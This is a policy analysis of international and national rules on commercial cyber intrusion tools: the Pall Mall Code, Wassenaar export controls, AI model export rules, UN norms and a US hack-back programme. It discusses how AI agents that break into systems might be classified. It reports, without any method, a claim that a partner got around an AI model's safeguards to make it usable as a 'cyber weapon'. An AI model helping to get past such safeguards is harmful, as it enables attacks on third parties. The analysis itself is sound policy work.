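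*Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) lists four pillars of the new text: compliance with regulations and norms, due diligence, risk management and compliance monitoring. The recommendations include a process for assessing risk, technical limits on access, and continuous monitoring of who can use a tool. The endorsements came from governments, not from companies or their trade bodies, so they do not commit any vendor to anything.

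AI was a key topic at the conference, according to Starks. The French Foreign Ministry said participants would continue their work as AI, "the growing automation of certain functions" and new business models raised new questions. Neither Starks nor Martin reports a commitment specific to AI.

### Four tools and the limits of the texts

The Code uses the term CCICs throughout but never defines it, so the annex to the London declaration is the best guide to which AI tools the Code covers.

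If a spyware company sells police forces an AI agent that breaks into phones, the agent is plainly a CCIC, whether the police run it themselves or the company runs it for them. The Code applies to the government that buys the agent, and under the guidelines, the company should vet that government and watch for abuse. A human operator can refuse an improper target, but neither the declaration nor the Code addresses what should replace that check when the agent chooses its own steps.

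The boundary is much less clear if the company describes the same agent as a product for security testing. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) describes a framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks that reveal weaknesses in an organisation's defences. Microsoft's threat researchers found that several state-linked groups and criminals were using Artex in real attacks, sometimes gaining privileged access within three hours of first targeting a victim. The annex excludes consensual testing from its account of hacking services, but the Code lists penetration testing among the possible legitimate uses of CCICs, which implies that a testing tool can be a CCIC. That reading makes more sense because the software has the same capabilities whoever runs it.

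An AI company's general model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, is harder to classify. Its developer sells it for writing, programming and other uses, so the developer does not look like a cyber intrusion company. The annex's phrase "similar high-end capabilities developed by other companies" could still cover the model. A model that can break into a hardened test network without help is arguably high-end, but the annex does not explain how similar a capability must be or whether the company must market it for hacking. If ability alone were enough, the rules could apply to every leading AI developer, but if marketing were the deciding factor, a company could avoid the rules by not marketing its model for hacking.

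Britain and France said they wanted the guidelines to give clarity to businesses "both within and peripherally to the industry", and AI companies may be among the peripheral ones. Some of the recommendations resemble what providers of hosted models already do, such as watching for misuse and closing accounts. The case for applying the guidelines to a model would be stronger if its developer removed the safeguards and sold that version to an intelligence agency for operations.

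A tool that an intelligence agency builds for itself mostly falls outside the texts, because nobody offers it on the market. EternalBlue would have fallen outside them for that reason. Some of the Code would still affect such a tool. The process for discovered vulnerabilities is not limited to flaws that a government buys, and the provision on former staff concerns their skills, whoever wrote the software they used. Any exploits the agency had bought and added to its tool would also count as CCICs. Custom work by a contractor for a single government is a grey area, because the annex refers to "off-the-shelf" products. Once a broker offers a stolen copy of an agency's tool for sale, the tool is on the market and meets the definition.

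The remaining case is the free open-weight model, whose release is hard to call commercial because the developer may have no customer and receive no payment. But a company usually trained the model and may earn money by hosting it, and the phrase about other companies' capabilities does not mention a price. Publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking would be about as uncontrolled as dissemination can get, but it would count as proliferation under the Code only if the model is a CCIC.

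Even if it were, most of the guidelines would be useless after a model's release, when the developer can no longer vet users or cut them off. The guidelines would work better against a company that builds an intrusion product around a free model and sells it, because that company has customers it can vet. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, but China was not among the 25 supporters that the British government listed in April 2025.

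### Criticisms and replies

Human rights groups object most to the lack of penalties. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre told Starks that the guidelines are not enough to hold the industry to account, and that there is little evidence that spyware companies meet even their minimum responsibilities. She wants binding conditions on government purchases, scrutiny of the whole supply chain, a guarantee that victims will learn of the attack and get a remedy, and, eventually, enforceable law.

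The French ministry replies that a voluntary code is not optional, because governments give their word before their peers, industries and citizens. In practice, governments can also punish a bad vendor without a new treaty, because they buy these tools and license their export. At a discussion in Washington in January 2026, a foreign government's representative said states could shun companies that stayed outside the rules and discourage others from buying from them, according to CyberScoop's *Industry, government, nonprofits weigh voluntary rules for commercial hacking tools*.

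That pressure works only on companies that want those governments' business. One participant at the same event said they had heard nothing "that makes me want to do any of this". Another accepted that vendors might earn more from countries outside the guidelines, but thought some would value making a living without contributing to the persecution or death of their products' victims. A third suggested that governments streamline their purchasing so that an approved vendor could sell to several of them at once. This seems the most promising of these ideas because it would give careful companies a financial reason to join.

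The main sellers of spyware have also been missing from the talks. Martin notes that the London launch drew large technology and security firms but not the companies whose products had been linked to abuses. Israel, home of NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, is not on the 2024 list of participants or the April 2025 list of supporters. Participants at the Washington event debated how to treat companies with bad records that want to sign up. The government representative asked how to stop such firms using the rules to "launder irresponsible behavior". One participant wanted clear punishment for companies that signed up and then ignored the rules, while another thought punitive rules would drive away the firms that most needed to change.

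Some participants have accused Britain and France of restricting other states' access to these tools while championing their own spyware industries. But the sponsors have never proposed abolishing the trade. The government representative said in Washington that "we do want that marketplace", with rules for responsible vendors and buyers. The United States is in a similar position. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) describes a memorandum that President Trump signed on 12 August, three months before his government endorsed the guidelines. It directs officials to authorise vetted companies to surveil and disrupt suspected foreign criminal hackers under federal oversight. The Code permits this because it asks for oversight, not abstention, but with more private firms holding intrusion tools, there will be more places from which the tools can leak.

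Access Now, a digital rights group, asked for mandatory technical kill switches, which would let a vendor disable a tool after selling it, but the guidelines do not mandate them. Natalia Krapiva, the group's senior tech-legal counsel, described the guidelines as the product of groups "with often contradicting views". Intelligence agencies have reason to resist kill switches, because a vendor that can switch off a tool may also be able to see when and where they are using it. A thief with the source code could probably also remove the switch. The demand is more realistic for AI tools, since a company that keeps its model on its own servers can already cut off a customer.

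Allison Pytlak, who directs the cyber programme at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, was more positive. She told Starks that negotiation had moved the guidelines from a heavy emphasis on national security towards a better balance with human rights. But she was concerned that countries are acting on their own, without a clear way to track what they do or a mechanism for reporting it. The Code's supporters wrote that they intend to review progress regularly, but without reports it will be hard to tell which of the 27 have changed their behaviour.

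### Implementation, and abuse in 2026

In March 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (2026) to help governments that support the Code apply their export rules to CCICs. The American sanctions on Operation Zero in February are the sort of penalty the Code recommends, but the US government imposed them under a trade-secrets law, and there is no sign that the Code prompted them. The next item on the process's agenda is how to carry out both the Code and the guidelines.

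In September two US senators and a congressman asked the Commerce Department to restrict trade with three Indian companies, BellTroX, CyberRoot and Sunkissed Organic Farms, formerly called Appin. SC Media's *US lawmakers ask government to ban 3 hack-for-hire firms* (2026) reports the lawmakers' allegation that the firms spent more than a decade hacking Americans, including business owners and their lawyers, to influence court cases. The London definitions cover hacking for hire, but India is on neither the 2024 list of participants nor the April 2025 list of supporters.

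In late October, less than two weeks before the third conference, Apple warned users in 99 countries that mercenary spyware had targeted them. Starks (2026), in *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections*, reports that the recipients included journalists and documentary filmmakers, and that Apple has now sent such warnings to people in more than 150 countries. Apple did not name the attackers. The number of countries cannot show whether abuse is rising, because it depends on how much spying Apple detects as well as how much occurs. Krapiva said repressive states were still using spyware against civil society and opposition figures.

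## Export controls and international norms for intrusion tools

The Pall Mall Code encourages governments to use export controls, and most of its supporters base their controls on the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Arrangement's 42 member states agree on lists of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member then requires licences for the listed items under its own law. The Arrangement is not a treaty, and it cannot punish a member that ignores a list. Every change needs consensus among the members, which include Russia. China and Israel are not members, though Israel follows the lists voluntarily.

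### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2017) recounts how the Arab Spring exposed repressive governments' use of Western surveillance products. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry on "intrusion software" to their export control list. According to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*, they had in mind companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments.

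The Wassenaar Arrangement's control entry defines intrusion software as software specially designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or alter data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside. Phone spyware meets this definition, and so do many exploits. The entry covers systems and software for the "generation, command and control or delivery" of intrusion software, and technology for developing it, meaning information such as designs and technical know-how. Exporting intrusion software itself does not require a licence under the entry.

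The members had good reason to take this indirect approach, because a control on the malware itself could have applied to a victim who crossed a border with an infected phone, or to a researcher who emailed a sample to a colleague abroad. Neither of them has the server that plants the spyware and collects the results, which is a large part of what a company like FinFisher sells. But the boundary is hard to find in real software. Just Security, an online law journal, warned that regulators would struggle to separate the software that runs an intrusion tool from the tool's components.

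### The American draft and the 2017 exemptions

In May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. It would have required a licence to export the covered products to any country except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for those that included or supported zero-day exploits. The draft drew 264 comments on the Federal Register's page, many of them hostile.

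Security researchers objected most to the control on technology. They routinely send details of exploits across borders, and American law can treat a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same office as an export. Google said it might need thousands of licences. Published research was exempt, but researchers who find a vulnerability normally tell the software's maker privately before they publish. The draft could therefore have required a licence for responsible private disclosure but not for publishing the details where attackers could read them.

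BIS shelved the draft, and the United States returned to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". In *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, Grooten (2017) welcomed the change for security work. Both exemptions require the recipient to be responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the fix, so they cover a researcher who reports a flaw to Microsoft but not someone who sells it to a broker like Operation Zero.

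### How the United States and the EU apply the entry

The United States adopted the Wassenaar entry through an interim rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in October 2021 and that took effect in March 2022. The rule requires a licence for every country except Canada, but an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports removes the requirement for most sales. The exception does not cover government customers in many countries, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, or most private customers in China and Russia. It also excludes any sale in which the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a computer without the owner's permission. This condition distinguishes security testing from intrusion better than anything in the Wassenaar text.

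The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 makes the entry legally binding in every member state, and national authorities issue the licences. The regulation also covers some unlisted products. A company needs a licence for an unlisted "cyber-surveillance item" if the authority warns that a customer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the company discovers such a plan through its own checks, it must tell the authority. This rule would rarely cover a general AI model, because it applies only to products specially designed for covert surveillance of people.

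### Rules aimed at AI models

The Biden administration added model weights to the US export control list in January 2025, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so control of a closed model would have ended once an open-weight model surpassed it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The entry stayed on the list until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

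By then the same administration had gone much further against one company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could find.

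The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. It had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. A third on 30 June lifted the requirement for both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes as an 18-day standoff.

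The November rule that removed the entry on weights also added a control on hardware. Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The control might hinder a company training a new model, but a thief could run a stolen model on a single rented server.

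China's draft AI export controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 technologies and explicitly distinguish between using a model and receiving it. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the strongest models as a main target. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to offer access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

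The draft matters for proliferation because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and a new model is not yet public when its developer wants to release it. So far Beijing seems to want to oversee these releases rather than end them. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. If China began refusing such releases, a leaked tool would remain more capable than the free models for longer.

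### One AI tool in four forms

Suppose an American company builds an AI agent that tests network security by breaking in with the owner's permission. The agent writes exploits, delivers them and directs them once they are inside. It closely fits the Wassenaar entry because the company designed it to generate, deliver and command intrusion software. An agent that only searched for vulnerabilities and reported them probably would not fit, nor would a general model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which its developer did not specially design for intrusion.

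If a customer abroad downloads the agent as ordinary software, the seller has exported it. Under the American exception, the seller needs no licence to supply a German company that wants to test its own network. The exception does not cover a sale to a Saudi ministry, even for an honest test. It also does not cover a sale to German police who want to use the agent to break into suspects' computers, because the owners have not agreed. A seller in the EU would need a licence to supply a customer outside the Union unless a general authorisation applied.

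Lawyers disagree about how export controls apply to hosted access. The agent stays on the company's servers and attacks the customer's network from there, so the controlled system never leaves the United States. The exploit does cross the border, but the drafters of the 2013 entry deliberately left exploits uncontrolled. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. The House of Representatives evidently thought BIS needed new powers, since it voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let the bureau regulate remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill was still before Congress at the end of July.

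The Commerce Department took the opposite position in its letter to Anthropic. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) makes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that a user receives answers and never sees the weights or the code. The essay concludes that access should not count as an export merely because a rival could train a copy on those answers, an objection the government could raise. American rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

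Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Whether the testing agent's answers needed a licence would then depend on their content. A report that helps a network's owner fix a flaw should qualify for the disclosure exemption, but detailed instructions for building an exploit might need a licence if sent to someone with no role in fixing the flaw. This theory has a better basis in the Wassenaar text than a ban on all foreign users, but the provider would have to judge answers one by one. EU regulators have a stronger argument for controlling hosted access, because the EU's definition of an export includes making software available electronically to people outside the Union.

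Suppose the company sends a foreign customer the weights so the customer can run the agent itself. If the company trained the model specifically to write and deliver exploits, the transfer looks much like the download, with the same exception. If the agent runs on a general model, the attack software around it is still on the list but the weights are not, because BIS removed the entry that would have covered them. The department could still send the company a letter. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology, but that does not settle which entry, if any, makes that technology subject to a licence. Under China's draft, a Chinese company in the same position would need permission if its model were among the restricted ones.

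Finally, the company could publish the weights and the attack software free. It would need no licence, because American rules exclude published software and technology, and the Wassenaar lists exclude software in the public domain. The company might therefore need a licence to give the agent to one foreign ministry but not to release it to everyone. Ending the exemption would not recover models already downloaded, and it would revive the researchers' objections of 2015. De Gregorio proposes controlling specific dangerous capabilities, such as consistent success at writing exploits for critical flaws, instead of whole models, which would require regulators to test models before release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only for goods that pass through physical chokepoints, which include chips but not software.

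### The UN norms

Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Israel, agreed on a set of voluntary norms at the United Nations in 2015. The General Assembly then called on all states to follow them. Under norm 13(i), states should protect the supply chain for digital products and "seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious ICT tools and techniques". Under norm 13(j), they should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. The experts did not define a malicious tool, forbid states from building one, or clearly commit governments to reporting the flaws that their own agencies find.

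The best evidence that voluntary agreements matter is the Wassenaar list. No member had to accept the 2013 entry, yet it became law in the EU, and in 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group, whose companies were already insolvent, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Norms can also affect what governments buy. In 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed security risks or that foreign governments had used for repression. The following year, officials paused Immigration and Customs Enforcement's $2 million contract with the spyware company Paragon to check whether it complied with the ban. Governments also use norms to assign blame. When the EU accused hackers in China of exploiting Microsoft's email servers in 2021, it cited the norms that all UN members had endorsed.

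Sceptics can find plenty of evidence in the same history. ICE lifted the pause in August 2025, months after WhatsApp said that Paragon's spyware had targeted journalists. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it only the next year, after leaked files exposed the company's customers. The NSA kept EternalBlue secret for more than a year and a half after an American expert agreed to norm 13(j). The American and British governments attributed NotPetya to Russia, whose expert had also agreed to the norm. China requires companies to report new flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, which looks like compliance with 13(j) but also lets the state see flaws before anyone has fixed them.

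Norms seem to work best when a government has already decided to restrain a company and wants a justification. They have much less effect on a government that wants the tool for itself.

### The American programme for private firms

President Trump's August 2026 memorandum on private companies hacking foreign criminal groups is a recent test of international norms for intrusion tools. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts one official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security in charge of the programme, and requires a company to get written approval for each operation. An operation can destroy a group's computers, but the two officials cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that accidentally accesses an American's computer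 must stop and report it, but no matching provision covers computers in other countries, such as France.

Chopin (2026), in *Le nouveau projet de Trump ?*, compares the companies to corsairs, privateers governments once licensed to attack enemy ships. He argues that the plan reverses a Western policy of keeping private firms out of cyberattacks and deprives other countries of any say over what happens on their networks. Roussey (2026), in *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations*, calls private "hack-backs" unacceptable from France's perspective and wants the international community to forbid them.

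The comparison with corsairs is only partly fair. Corsairs chose their own targets, while these companies act under federal control, and the United States would be responsible for what they do. But the companies can propose operations and sign commercial agreements with businesses that supply information about threats, so a company could profit from finding more targets. The Paris Call, a declaration that France launched in 2018 and the United States joined in 2021, opposes hacking back by companies "for their own purposes or those of other non-State actors". American officials can say that these companies serve the government's purposes, though the commercial agreements make that less convincing.

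Under the 2015 UN report, states also "must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts using ICTs", as quoted in Lawfare's *France's Cyberdefense Strategic Review and International Law*. Whether the American plan breaks this rule depends on whether entering a computer in another country without permission is wrongful. France has said since 2019 that a state's unauthorised intrusion into French systems may violate French sovereignty. Britain, its partner in the Pall Mall Process, does not accept that international law contains a separate rule against violating sovereignty. The two sponsors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same American operation.

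Norm 13(i) has had little visible influence on the plan. The memorandum requires standards for facility security and staff vetting, which could make a leak less likely. It also lets the departments demand a bond of at least $1 million from each company. That minimum is half the value of a single contract that Peter Williams signed for stolen exploit code. Norm 13(j) covers the reporting of vulnerabilities, but the published text does not mention reporting those that companies find or use. Its requirement for federal control may come more from American computer-crime law, which exempts authorised law-enforcement work, than from anything agreed at the UN.

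Critics in the United States have raised more practical objections. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings that operations could escalate or that victims could blame the wrong attacker. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (CSIS, 2026) finds that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the effort succeeds. The officials in charge must report on the programme by February 2027, but only to the White House, so France may not learn of an operation on its networks unless it detects the intrusion itself.
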